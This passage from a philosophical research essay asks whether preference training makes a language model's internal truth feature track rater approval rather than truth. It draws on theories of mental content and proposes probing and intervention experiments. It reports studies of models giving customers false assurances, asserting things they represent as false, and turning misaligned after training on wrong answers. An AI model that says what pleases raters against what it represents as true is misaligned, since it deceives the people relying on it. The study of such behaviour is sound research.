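where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average beliefs when the model makes the claim and when it does not, σ*ₚ* is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and *q* is the share of cases in which it makes the claim. Suppose a model has a belief of 0.9 about five products and 0.1 about another five. If it makes the claim only for the first five, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If training leads it to make the claim for four of the other five as well, the correlation falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67, although no belief has changed.

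The index is also 0 for a model that always claims the opposite of what it believes, because the formula ignores the sign of the correlation. This fits Frankfurt's account of bullshit, since a consistent liar has to keep track of the truth. A model that departs from its beliefs only when stating them would disappoint a customer gets an intermediate score.

*Machine Bullshit* reports that training mainly weakened the link between the model's claims and the truth, rather than the model's ability to identify what was true. The preservation view would predict this. The comparison bears more directly on the question than those of Du and colleagues and Ying and colleagues, because the training between the two versions of the model rewarded approval.

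But this index takes the model's belief from its answer to a multiple-choice question rather than from a feature, so it also reflects any changes preference training made to the processing between the feature and the answer. Suppose a feature has an activity of −1 when the product lacks 5G, and the model answers "yes" with probability σ(2 × activity + *b*). If training raises *b* from 0 to 2.5, the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.62, and the model's belief appears to have changed although the feature's activity is still −1. Training might also alter the feature that the model uses with customers while the multiple-choice format draws on another one, and the measured belief would then stay the same.

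A belief measured this way is therefore more useful as evidence when it stays accurate than when it changes. If the model still answers the multiple-choice question correctly, some part of its activity must carry the information, but a wrong answer could mean that either the information or the model's use of it has changed. The shopping test also concerns a fact written in the prompt. A model can read a table correctly without any feature that separates true statements about the world from false ones, and where the table is blank there is no fact for such a feature to register. The odds of a false assurance rose most in the blank cases, where tracking the truth could have helped least. They rose about 21-fold there, compared with about 16-fold where the table showed that the product lacked the feature.

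The preference-trained models in *Machine Bullshit* would be good subjects for probes because researchers could also probe the versions from before preference training. Wen and colleagues do not report doing this for their own model.

Mytsyk and colleagues further trained a sycophantic model to resist pressure from users, and its accuracy rose even though the reward contained no correct answers. This training can't teach a model that Australia's capital is Canberra if it had no way of knowing, so the correct answers that reappeared must have been available in the network while it was still giving in to users. They need not have come from an unchanged truth feature, since the model could have drawn on one of the new representations of facts that Du and colleagues found after post-training.

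## How theories of content decide what a feature is for

Two researchers could agree on every measurement of a truth feature and every step of the training that shaped it, and still disagree about what the feature is for. Psychologists have the same difficulty deciding whether infants represent other people's beliefs or only track their behavior, an example Shea (2018) gives in *Representation in Cognitive Science*. Such disputes often continue after everyone agrees about what the infant responds to and what it does, because philosophers have no agreed theory of what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another.

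The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* surveys theories that explain what a state represents (its content) by its function, or by the function of the systems that produce or use it. Most supporters trace functions to a history of selection or learning, but disagree about which part of that history matters. The function a truth feature gets from a training run can therefore depend on which theory is applied.

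### The frog and the fly

A frog snaps at anything small and dark that moves past its eyes. In a pond, such things are usually flies and therefore food. A state of the frog's brain triggers the snap, and philosophers have long argued about whether that state represents a small dark moving thing, a fly or food. When the frog snaps at a pellet someone has flicked past it, the state misrepresents the pellet if it means "food", but not if it means "small dark moving thing".

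The table matches the frog's case to a preference-trained model.

| Frog | Language model | Role in the history |
|---|---|---|
| Small dark moving thing | Text that looks like a sound assertion | Triggers the internal state |
| Fly | True claim | Usually comes with both of the others |
| Food | Claim that the rater accepts | Brings the benefit |

It seldom matters whether one says that a frog snaps at "flies" or at "food", even though a beetle is food and not a fly. Williams, for instance, writes that the snapping persisted because little black flying things tended to be flies "(or nutritious objects)". With language models, the corresponding choice is between truth and approval, and the whole dispute is about which one a feature tracks. The two differ when a rater is mistaken, as when the rater accepts the false statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia".

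The comparison with a frog is imperfect. A frog snaps at whatever activates an internal state, whereas a truth feature responds to statements anywhere in a text, and the model's later layers determine its answer. The model can therefore use the feature to avoid a claim as well as to make one.

### What the answer needs in order to succeed

In Ruth Millikan's theory, a signal's content depends on the systems that use it, which she calls its consumers. When a beaver splashes its tail, the consumers are the nearby beavers that dive for cover. For the frog's brain state, one consumer is the prey-catching system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan finds the content by considering past occasions when such systems helped preserve themselves, and asking how the signal had to correspond to the world for them to do this. Snapping fed frogs only when there was food where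 they snapped, so the state means that there is frog food there. The signal need not have been reliable, only right often enough to be useful.

In a language model, the consumer of the truth feature is the readout. Suppose the readout gives whichever answer the feature marks. Training strengthened this arrangement only when the rater accepted the answer, regardless of whether it was true. On Millikan's theory, the feature then means that the rater will accept the claim, as the approval argument concludes.

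The result changes if the model uses the feature to find the true answer and then avoids that answer when the rater believes otherwise. This readout works only if the feature corresponds to truth, even though every reward comes from approval. Applying Millikan's theory therefore requires knowing how the network uses the feature as well as what raters reward.

Critics say Millikan's theory makes contents too specific. An infected fly or a nearby crow could kill a frog, so the frog's past success required uninfected food with no crow around. Similarly, a model's past success required an answer that wasn't too long and a rater who read it correctly and accepted the claim. Millikan can exclude constant background conditions, such as gravity for the frog or a working server for the model, because they don't vary with the signal. But answer length and rater attention do vary, so her supporters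 need another reason to exclude them.

Paul Pietroski's objection is closer to the case of a truth feature. He imagines colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives them a brain state that responds to red, and they enjoy the sensation, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see red things such as the rising sun. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf here, and the kimu do not represent red. Pietroski thinks this is wrong, because a kimu would join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them.

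A truth feature that stayed accurate through preference training would resemble the kimu's brain state. It would respond to true claims and persist because true claims usually please raters. Millikan accepts the result for the kimu, so she would presumably accept that the feature represents approval, even if the network could not recognise a rater.

David Papineau's related theory defines a belief's content by the conditions under which acting on it would satisfy a desire. For example, a belief that sends someone to the fridge for food means that there is food in the fridge, because going there would satisfy the desire for food only if there were food there. On this theory, a model's feature represents approval if the model desires approval, and truth if it desires to answer truthfully. But Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question whether language models have desires.

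### What activates the feature

In Karen Neander's theory, a signal's content depends on the system that produces it. A perceptual state represents whatever the detector was selected to respond to, which must be something that can cause the response. A fly's size, darkness and motion affect a frog's eye, but its nutritional value does not. The frog's state therefore represents a small dark moving thing, and a frog that snaps at a pellet makes no perceptual error. Neander and Peter Schulte also argue that theories that base content on benefit fit badly with the science of vision, in which brains represent the visible surfaces of objects before their invisible properties.

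The truth feature can respond only to the text it receives, through weights that earlier text shaped. A rater's approval can't activate it, because the rater sees the answer only after the network has produced it. The present fact that Canberra is Australia's capital can't activate it either. If Australia moved its government to Sydney tonight, a model that had finished training would respond to "Canberra is the capital of Australia" tomorrow just as it does today. Neander's theory therefore suggests that the feature represents claims that fit what the model has absorbed from its training. Its activity on a widely repeated falsehood could then be correct.

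That content may be too shallow. Schulte extends Neander's theory by making perceptual constancies central, according to an abstract by Lance Balthazar on PhilArchive. White paper looks white at noon and under a yellow lamp, although different light reaches the eye, which suggests that vision represents the paper's colour rather than the light. Truth features show a similar constancy, since Marks and Tegmark's probes trained on number comparisons also worked on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. But a feature that tracked what people commonly assert would show the same constancy.

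On Neander's theory, preference training could change the feature's content by changing what activates it. If the feature became active on "Sydney" whenever the user had just asserted that answer, and training kept this response because it earned reward, the feature could come to represent what the user asserts. It could not come to represent a belief of the rater's that left no trace in the prompt or in anything the model has learnt, because nothing would connect that belief to the feature's activity.

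### What learning recruited the feature to indicate

In Fred Dretske's theory, a state indicates a condition if, given suitable background circumstances, the condition always holds when the state occurs. In his example, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if only visitors ring doorbells in the neighbourhood. If people started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels rang them, a ringing doorbell would no longer indicate that someone is at the door. A state represents a condition if learning recruited the state to control behaviour because it indicated that condition.

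In the earlier example, raters are wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions. If the feature always marks the true answer, it indicates truth without exception but matches the raters' beliefs on only 900 questions. If training changes it to always mark the answer the raters believe, it indicates their beliefs without exception and matches the truth on only 900. The raters and their rewards are the same in both cases. The answer Dretske's theory gives therefore depends on how the feature behaved during training, which can't be determined from the reward alone.

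No real truth feature is likely to meet Dretske's strict standard, which requires a probability of one, so his theory, taken literally, would give the feature neither function. Dretske sometimes writes of the "maximally indicated state", which suggests a looser standard, but he did not develop the idea. Under a looser standard, researchers could compare how well the feature tracked truth and belief on the 100 questions where they differ.

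Dretske also worried about how far into the world a state's content extends. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with too much oxygen, where they die. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. In 1986, Dretske proposed that a state can represent a distant thing only if the creature can learn new ways of detecting that thing, because then no fixed list of nearer signs could be the content instead.

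Barry Loewer objected that the list does become fixed at death, when learning ends. A language model's list becomes fixed when developers stop updating its weights, though the model goes on answering questions. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard learning from examples in a prompt as genuine learning. If they are right, a deployed model can still add new textual signs of a fact to the list, although these additions disappear when the conversation ends.

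### What explains why the behaviour stabilised

Shea's theory first identifies which of a system's outputs count as successes. In a forum on his book, he proposes that these are its "task functions", the outcomes that correct representation helps to explain. Learning from feedback can give a system a task function by stabilising the behaviour that produces an outcome. An internal state then gets its content from the correlation that most directly explains how the system achieves that outcome.

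Preference training stabilised the answers that raters approved, so those answers count as successes. If the readout gives whichever answer the feature marks, the most direct explanation of its success is that the feature correlates with what raters believe. The feature's correlation with truth helps only because truth correlates with belief, so the feature represents belief. But if the readout uses the feature to identify true answers to avoid, the correlation with truth explains the success directly, and the feature represents truth.

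Williams uses Shea's account to argue that the accuracy of answers helps to stabilise a model's behaviour "via a human-mediated training algorithm". The frog example gives some support for counting an indirect cause like this, since being a fly helps the frog only because flies are nutritious. But if eating a nourishing beetle counts as a success for the frog, then giving a false answer that the rater believes should count as a success for the model.

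Shea also allows a designer's purpose to supply a task function. The review *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea* points out that stabilisation is sufficient for a task function but not necessary. If a company designs a model to answer truthfully, and the model does so over a wide range of questions, true answers may count as successes whatever the raters rewarded. Identical networks could then have features with different functions if their developers had different aims.

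### The retinal image

The approval argument relies on the rater's belief screening off truth from reward, but the frog's eye suggests that this may not settle what a feature represents. Light from a fly forms an image on the retina, which affects the frog's brain. If *S* is the brain state, *I* the retinal image and *F* the presence of a fly, then

$$P(S \mid I, F) = P(S \mid I).$$

The retinal image screens off the fly, because anything else that produced the same image would cause the same snap. Yet philosophers do not usually conclude that the frog represents its retina. Similarly, people see a chair across the room, not a pattern of activity in their eyes. Screening off is therefore not enough to make the nearer thing the content. If the frog can represent the fly, a feature might represent truth even though the rater's belief screens it off.

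The reply is that the rater's approval comes after the answer and delivers the reward, as food does after a successful snap, whereas the retinal image comes before the brain state and carries information to it. Food also screens off flies from survival, because a frog that has swallowed a given amount of nourishment does equally well whether it came from a fly or a beetle. Approval is therefore in the same position as food, which is what the frog represents on Millikan's theory.

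Millikan can say that the frog's signal represents food rather than the sugar that later enters its blood, because the food has to be there when the frog snaps, whereas the sugar enters the blood as a result. Similarly, a rater may already believe that Sydney is the capital when the model answers, whereas her click is a result of the answer. This makes her belief a better candidate than her click for what the model's feature represents, even though the click is closer to the reward. The argument is weaker when a persuasive answer changes her mind, because the belief that leads to the reward did not exist beforehand.

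Millikan's theory may not clearly exclude the retinal image as the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that frogs normally catch food only if it produces a suitable retinal image, so the image may also be among the conditions for past success. On Neander's theory, approval's role in delivering the reward does not make it the content, because approval does not activate the feature. She would therefore reject the comparison between approval and food. The comparison supports the approval argument only if benefit determines content.

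The retinal objection is stronger when applied to pretraining. Facts about Australia reached the network through what people wrote, much as information about a fly reaches the frog's brain through its eye. The writers' beliefs may screen off the facts without being what the feature represents. But pretraining also scores each prediction against what people wrote, so text plays the role of the frog's food as well as its eye. Someone who thinks content depends on what activates a feature can still use the retinal case to defend a truth function that began in pretraining. That defense is harder to make if content depends on benefit, because the benefit came from predicting text correctly.

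### Which part of the history counts

Penguins' ancestors used their forelimbs to fly, but flight is not the function of a penguin's flippers. To explain this, Peter Godfrey-Smith (1994) proposed that a trait's function depends on the effects that led natural selection to maintain it recently. Selection can maintain a trait without changing it, by removing harmful mutations as they arise.

This "modern history" account was meant for organisms, and applying it to a single network requires a broader idea of selection. Justin Garson has argued that selection can occur when some things last longer than others, even if nothing reproduces. On that view, the connections that survive learning in a brain could acquire functions, and perhaps the weights that survive training in a network could too.

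If recent training determines function, the order of the training stages matters. Tülu 3's training ended with checkable problems, so a feature in that model might have the function of tracking correct answers. The last stage of DeepSeek's R1 used preference reward models as well as checkable problems, so a feature there might have a mixed function. Shea calls his account a "very modern history" theory, which gives recent feedback a large role, but the label leaves open how many training steps count as recent.

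The penalty for moving away from the reference model can help a truth feature survive, but it does not select the feature for tracking truth. It discourages changes to the reference model's answers, whether or not those answers are true. If the reference model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, the penalty helps to preserve that error. This makes the penalty more like DNA repair, which preserves a gene's sequence whether or not the gene is useful, than like natural selection, which removes harmful mutations.

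Mixing pretraining text into the later stage is a better candidate, because it applies the original training pressure again. Ouyang and colleagues did this in one version of their method. Suppose that making the feature follow raters' beliefs would raise the average reward by 0.10 and the average error in predicting text by 0.03. If the combined objective gives text error a weight of 1, training favors the change, because the gain of 0.10 exceeds the penalty of 0.03. If the weight is 5, the penalty is 0.15 and training works against the change. The mixture can therefore maintain whatever function pretraining gave the feature, so it maintains a truth function only if pretraining supplied one.

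Schwartz identifies a weakness in modern history accounts in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*. A trait may have persisted because there was no variation for selection to act on, or because selection favoured some other effect. Similarly, preference training might never have produced a rival to a truth feature, or might have kept the feature because raters approve of true answers.

In *The Continuing Usefulness Account of Proper Function* (2002), Schwartz proposes that a trait keeps a function if selection favoured it for a certain effect, perhaps long ago, and that effect has recently been useful. If a truth feature helps to win approval by identifying true answers, then its tracking of truth has recently been useful. If pretraining also selected the feature for tracking truth, the feature keeps that function, even if preference training rewarded only approval. The preservation view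 is therefore easier to defend on Schwartz's account than on Godfrey-Smith's.

### When there may be no answer

According to PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content*, the main objection to these theories is that they can't assign determinate functions. Jerry Fodor made this objection using the example of a frog in a pond where all small dark moving things are flies. A frog that snaps at small dark moving things there eats exactly as well as one that snaps at flies. Natural selection favours both equally, so the history of selection seems unable to show whether the frog's brain state represents flies or small dark moving things.

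Sober's test of varying one property while holding the other fixed only partly answers the question. The frogs would not have snapped at pale flies, but they would have snapped at dark flies that contained no nourishment, and starved. Both properties therefore mattered to the history, but at different points. The test doesn't establish whether the cause of the snap or the source of the benefit determines the content, which is what Neander and Millikan disagree about.

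The difficulty for a truth feature is greatest where truth and approval coincide, as they always would with perfect raters. Someone who accepts Fodor's objection can say that there would then be no fact about whether the feature's function was to track truth or approval.

The 100 questions that raters get wrong might settle whether the feature's function is to track truth or what raters believe, but only if the feature contributed to the answers. Preference training could have strengthened the separate route that Chen, Ying and colleagues found for users' opinions, and the truth feature might have had no effect on answers when the user was wrong. In that case, the feature would have contributed to rewarded answers only on questions where truth and belief coincided, and its function could remain indeterminate despite the raters' errors.

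A feature could also become active both on true claims and on anything the user has just asserted. If we took it to represent claims that are "true or asserted by the user", its activity on a user's false claim that Sydney is Australia's capital would not be a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If a theory counts every cause of a state as part of that state's content, the state can never be mistaken, so the change in activity alone can't show that the feature has acquired a new function.

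The indeterminacy view has the advantage of not requiring an answer that the training history may be unable to supply, but it makes re-functioning hard to assess. If it was indeterminate both before and after preference training whether a feature tracked truth or belief, there may be no fact about whether one function replaced the other. Some features may still have determinate functions. Raters' errors about diets could give one feature a determinate function, while the function of another, used mainly for capitals, stayed indeterminate.

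### Functions without history

In all the historical theories, a feature's function depends on how the feature arose. Cao observes that this view fits poorly with scientific practice and with many people's intuitions about Swampman, an exact copy of a person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman would behave just like the original person, but on a strictly historical theory his brain states would at first have no functions and represent nothing.

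The problem takes a more practical form in distillation, where developers train a student model to reproduce the answers of a preference-trained teacher without any rater judging the student. On Millikan's theory, a feature in the student may then have the function of tracking what the teacher would answer, because the student succeeded by matching the teacher. The same feature could therefore have different functions in the two models even if their weights were identical.

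Robert Cummins's systemic theory avoids this because function, in his sense, does not depend on a part's history. A part's function is its contribution to some ability of the whole system. If researchers are explaining how a model answers factual questions, the feature's function may be to separate true claims from false ones. If they are explaining how the model wins approval, the same activity may have the function of helping to predict which answers raters will accept. Preference training changes the feature's function relative to a given ability only if it changes what the feature contributes to that ability. The identical student and teacher therefore have features with the same functions. However, the theory has trouble explaining how a feature can malfunction. Some of its defenders treat malfunction as statistically unusual behaviour, so the feature's activity on "Sydney" would count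 as a malfunction only if such cases were rare.

Fodor's own theory also doesn't require a history of selection. Suppose a feature responds both to true claims and to false ones that the user asserts. On Fodor's theory, it represents truth if its response to the user's false claims depends on its response to true claims, but not the other way round. This could happen if the network treats a user's assertion as evidence. If the feature would still respond to users' assertions even if its link with truth were broken, it does not represent truth on this theory.

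The table gives the function that each approach would assign to a truth feature after preference training, and the fact about training that matters most.

| Theory | Verdict | Training fact on which it turns |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Approval if the model simply gives the answer that the feature marks; truth if it also uses the feature to avoid true answers | What the readout needed from the feature in order to earn reward |
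| Neander | Text that looks like a sound assertion, possibly including whatever the user asserts | What activated the feature, and whether training kept that response because it earned reward |
| Dretske | Truth or raters' beliefs, whichever the feature indicated when training recruited it; neither on his strict standard | How the feature behaved on questions that raters got wrong |
| Shea | Raters' beliefs or truth, depending on the readout; truth may also follow from the developers' design | What stabilised the answers, and what the developers designed the model to do |
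| Godfrey-Smith | Whatever recent training selected the feature for | The order of the stages, and whether pretraining text remained in the mixture |
| Schwartz | Truth, if pretraining selected the feature for tracking it | Whether tracking truth still helped to earn reward |
| Indeterminacy view | No fact of the matter where truth and approval coincided | Whether the feature contributed to answers on which they differed |
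| Cummins | Depends on which ability of the model one wants to explain | None, since only the finished network matters |
| Fodor's own theory | Truth, if the response to users' false claims depends on the response to true ones and not the reverse | None, except through its effect on the finished network |

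## An experiment that would separate the four views

On most theories of function, what a truth feature is for depends on facts about training that outsiders can't recover from a finished chatbot, such as how the feature behaved on questions that raters got wrong. Researchers could record those facts if they ran the preference training themselves, with raters whose mistakes they knew in advance.

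### Information, use and the possibility of error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity in a language model represents a property of its input. The activity must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some internal state of the model can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

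A probe tests for information. For a property *Z* and activity *h*, the amount of information is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once the activity is known. If half of a set of claims are true, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. A probe's expected error, measured by cross-entropy, can't be lower than *H*(*Z* | *h*). A probe with an error of 0.2 bits on new claims is therefore evidence that the activity carries at least 0.8 bits about truth.

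To test whether a model uses information about a property, researchers alter the model's activity so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, and leave other information alone as far as they can. If the model's output gets worse, the model was using the information. Harding lets researchers decide what counts as worse. This choice matters for a truth feature because accuracy and reward can move in opposite directions. Suppose the feature becomes active on "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and the model endorses the claim. Its accuracy falls, but its reward rises if the rater believes the claim.

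*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops Harding's third criterion, objecting that tying representation to a particular task makes the notion less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the criterion redundant for its own purposes. An experiment to separate the four views still needs it, because the views disagree about which activity is an error. The experiment has to apply the criterion using both accuracy and reward as measures.

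Williams proposes tightening two rival correspondences separately to see which one improves performance more. Here, the rivals are correspondence with truth and correspondence with approval. The test works only if the two sometimes differ. Researchers can also loosen each correspondence, and loosening the one the model relies on should do more damage. Loosening may be the more sensitive test. In the 2023 experiment on city coordinates that Williams discusses, pushing activity away from the correct location hurt performance much more than pushing it closer helped, perhaps because the models were already near their best.

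### Copies of one model

Every copy starts from the same base model, and one copy stays untrained. The others learn the question-and-answer format from the same example answers, which avoid the test topics. One of these stops there, and three go on to preference training with the same prompts, penalty and number of steps. Only the source of the reward differs:

- raters who believe that the largest city in any country, state or province is its capital;
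- raters who know their capitals but believe that every animal living in the sea is a fish;
- an answer key that someone has verified.

The experiment needs a copy whose training stops after the example answers because those answers can cause changes that look like effects of the raters. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared the checkpoints that models' developers had released after each stage of post-training. The models' judgements of whether a human or an AI had written a text changed mostly during training on example answers, and the preference stages usually added little.

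Each group of raters follows a rule because random mistakes would average out in the reward model. The two groups also serve as controls for each other. If both copies changed the same way on capitals, the first group's false belief could not be the cause, since the second group does not share it. A program could apply each rule in place of the raters, which would give every claim a known approval label and remove any preference for tact or length.

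The training prompts should not contain a user's opinion, or the model could earn reward by copying the user without tracking what raters believe. Researchers also need to check that the model sometimes answers "Sydney" before preference training begins, because reward can strengthen only answers the model produces.

### Four equal cells

The test claims come from a grid like this one for the raters who confuse capitals with largest cities:

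| | Raters approve | Raters reject |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is the capital of France | Canberra is the capital of Australia |
| False | Sydney is the capital of Australia | Lyon is the capital of France |

In an ordinary set of 1,000 claims, truth and approval might agree on 900. A feature that tracked truth perfectly would then predict approval 90 per cent of the time, and could easily be mistaken for an approval feature. In a set of 400 claims, with 100 for each combination of truth and approval, the same feature would predict approval only 50 per cent of the time, which is chance. A feature that tracked approval perfectly would likewise predict truth only at chance.

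Balance also matters when researchers look for the direction in the first place. Suppose a claim's activity is *T***t** + *A***a**, where *T* is 1 for true claims and −1 for false ones, *A* is 1 for approved claims and −1 for rejected ones, and **t** and **a** are separate directions for truth and approval. The difference of averages between true and false claims is then

$$2\mathbf{t} + 2\rho\,\mathbf{a},$$

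where ρ is the correlation between truth and approval. If half of the 1,000 claims are true and the disagreements are evenly divided, ρ is 0.8, so the supposed truth direction contains a large share of the approval direction. In the balanced set, ρ is 0 and only **t** remains.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran into a version of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models on both correct and systematically wrong labels for 12 kinds of question. On the harder questions about capitals, a probe fitted to the wrong labels still scored 0.89 at ranking true answers above false ones, while a probe fitted to the correct labels scored 0.93 (0.5 is chance). The gap was so small that the results for capitals were too noisy to interpret.

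The claims should also be ones that the base model gets right. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a map can show that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but not how a model classifies it. All claims about the same place should be used either to fit a probe or to test it, so that the probe can't succeed by recognising places it was fitted on.

### Reading the feature in each copy

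Researchers fit a truth probe to the untrained copy and apply it unchanged to the others. If the probe still separates true from false on the disputed claims, where truth and approval differ, the old feature has kept its correlation with truth. If the probe fails, the information may have vanished or moved to another direction. Researchers can distinguish these two cases by fitting a new truth probe to each copy.

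A fresh probe for approval is harder to interpret. The base model probably represents the sizes of cities, and a probe could compute rater approval from them, so the probe's success means little unless the same kind of probe does worse on the untrained copy. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) discusses this problem for sums that a model gets wrong, where a probe that recovers the correct sum may have learnt to add the two numbers itself. The probes recovered the correct sums accurately only in deeper layers, which is evidence against this explanation, but the paper does not claim to rule it out.

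The result also depends on where in the prompt researchers apply the probe. Laubrock applied probes from base models to their post-trained versions and measured the drop in *d*′, which is 0 at chance and about 2 when a probe ranks 92 per cent of pairs correctly. Over the words of the text itself, the average drop was at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last position in the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average drop in the upper third of the network was between 0.7 and 1.9. Testing only the last position would have greatly overstated how much post-training changed the model's representation of the text.

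### Two networks that behave the same

For the interventions, suppose each copy judges all 400 claims as true or false and earns a reward when its verdict matches the raters' belief. Researchers move each claim's activity along the truth direction to the value typical of true claims or false claims, depending on which it is, so the feature matches the facts exactly. They then do the same along the approval direction. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that earn a reward, followed by the percentage that are accurate, for three imaginary networks.

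| How the network reaches its verdicts | Before | Feature matched to truth | Feature matched to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature marks approved claims, and the readout endorses them | 90 / 50 | 50 / 100 | 100 / 50 |
| The feature marks true claims, and the readout reverses it on disputed claims | 90 / 50 | 100 / 50 | 50 / 100 |
| The feature marks true claims, but a separate route decides the disputed ones | 90 / 50 | 95 / 55 | 95 / 55 |

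Before the intervention, we can't distinguish these networks by counting correct or rewarded verdicts, but afterwards they differ clearly. If the feature tracks approval, setting it to match the truth lowers the reward. If the model uses a truth feature to identify true answers it should avoid, doing so raises the reward. If the model ignores the feature on disputed claims, both interventions have the same effect.

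Scoring only accuracy would misleadingly suggest that the feature works best when it tracks approval. In the network that reverses its truth feature, making the feature match approval raises accuracy to 100 per cent, because the readout turns the feature's wrong marks into right answers.

Researchers can also transplant activity between copies. If activity over the words of "Sydney is the capital of Australia" from a belief-trained copy makes a copy without preference training accept the claim, then training has changed how the model processes the claim, not only how it answers. Laubrock made such transplants between each of two base models and its version trained on example answers, using summaries of textbook chapters as the text. From layer 14 of 32 onwards, activity over the text carried none of the change in the models' judgements, while activity at the positions after the text carried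 much or all of it. In lower layers, activity over the text carried part of the change in one model, so transplants at a single layer could miss a change to the feature.

### How quickly the truth comes back

The last measurement is how much retraining a copy needs before it answers truthfully again. Researchers would train it briefly on verified answers about half of the disputed places and test it on the rest. The training examples would not contain the capitals in the test, so correct answers would have to come from information the model still had.

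Laubrock tried something similar without changing any weights, by putting labelled examples in the prompt. With 16 examples, judgements of short chat messages improved reliably in 8 of 11 conditions. But the post-trained models still did worse than their base models in all five comparisons, so the examples removed only part of the deficit.

Fast recovery would count against the idea that training had destroyed the information, though the original truth feature need not have carried it.

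### What each view predicts

| View | Base model's probe on disputed claims | Interventions | Return of truthful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Follows the raters' false belief, but only on the topic that the copy's raters get wrong | Matching the feature to approval raises reward, and matching it to truth lowers it | Slow, because the feature has to change back |
| Truth | Follows truth more closely after training on verified answers than before | Loosening the match with truth does more harm after verified training than before | No clear prediction for the copies with mistaken raters |
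| Preservation | Follows truth in every copy | Matching the feature to truth raises reward, or both interventions have the same effect | Fast, because only the readout has to change |
| Nothing to lose | Follows common assertion in the untrained copy, and may follow raters afterwards | In the untrained copy, a closer match with common assertion improves text prediction more than a closer match with truth | Fast, if the model can still imitate a well-informed speaker |

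The four cells don't test the "nothing to lose" view properly, because most texts that name a capital for Australia probably name Canberra. Researchers would need to vary a third property, whether people usually assert the claim. With eight cells, 50 claims in each would keep the total at 400. Suitable claims may be hard to find, since a base model must have learned the truth even though most texts get it wrong.

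The untrained copy also offers the best test between the truth and preservation views. Following Williams, researchers would score it on how well it predicts text, not on whether its answers are true. If matching the truth more closely improved those predictions more than matching common assertion more closely, the model would already be using the truth before any rater was involved. This would undermine the claim that preference training first supplied a truth function.

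### Models trained on wrong answers

Researchers have already tried parts of this design. Du and colleagues applied a base model's truth probe to post-trained versions of that model, but on claims that most raters would judge correctly. Three other studies trained models on labels or answers that were systematically wrong, though they used example answers instead of raters' preferences.

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and wrongly when "Bob" did. For example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 12 + 15 = 37. Probes fitted to correct labels in Alice's prompts mostly still followed the truth in Bob's. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the difference between a probe that had learnt Bob's errors and one that had learnt the correct answers, and 75 per cent when the test questions were harder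 than those used to fit the probe. The result was clearest in the middle layers and less predictable in later ones.

This is good evidence that a model can give wrong answers by rule while its features still separate true from false. But the same training rewarded correct answers in Alice's prompts, so a truth feature remained useful throughout training. The copies in the proposed experiment would be trained without any prompts that reward correct answers on the disputed topic.

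Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The model then made the same kinds of errors when it wrote its own answers, but in multiple-choice questions it still gave the true answer a higher probability. The training also made a truth probe worse at distinguishing these errors from true answers, and this effect was larger when the training answers were more wrong.

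In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught the model false versions of 12 recent news events. One set of training answers only asserted the false outcome, and another described a coherent world in which it had happened. Both sets made the model assert the falsehood. After training on the detailed descriptions, the probe usually scored the false outcome as more true than the real one. After training on the assertions alone, the real outcome usually still scored higher. The proposed experiment should therefore include both short and detailed answers, because rewarding "Sydney" alone might change only the readout, while rewarding paragraphs about Sydney's parliament might change the feature.

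Training on known falsehoods also affected the model's replies to unrelated questions. After training on the most wrong mathematical answers, more than 60 per cent of these replies were misaligned, meaning harmful or otherwise contrary to what developers intend, compared with 4 per cent after training on the mildest errors. Differences between a belief-trained copy and a verified one may therefore have little to do with truth features.

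Laubrock came closest to the balanced design. He fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model on the same 20,000 conversations, plus about 2,000 judgements of whether a human or an AI had written a news text. In one condition the labels were correct. In another, he labelled formal texts "AI" and informal ones "human", and these labels were correct exactly half the time. Other copies received random labels, an unrelated task or no added judgements. The models' answers shifted in the direction the labels implied, while probes over the text changed little.

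Even correct labels made the models rank chat messages the wrong way round, though they improved judgements of newspaper articles and textbook summaries. The signs of AI writing in news differ from those in chat, and the models' answers followed the signs from news. These results fit the preservation view, but authorship is a property of the text in front of the model, whereas whether Canberra is a capital depends on a fact the model has to recall.

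### What the results could not settle

A linear probe can miss a feature completely. Suppose true claims have activity of either (1, 1) or (−1, −1) along two dimensions, and false claims have either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). If all four are equally common, the average activity is the same for true and false claims, so a probe based on the difference between those averages would find nothing. A nonlinear probe would detect the pattern, but a more powerful probe is also more likely to compute the answer itself.

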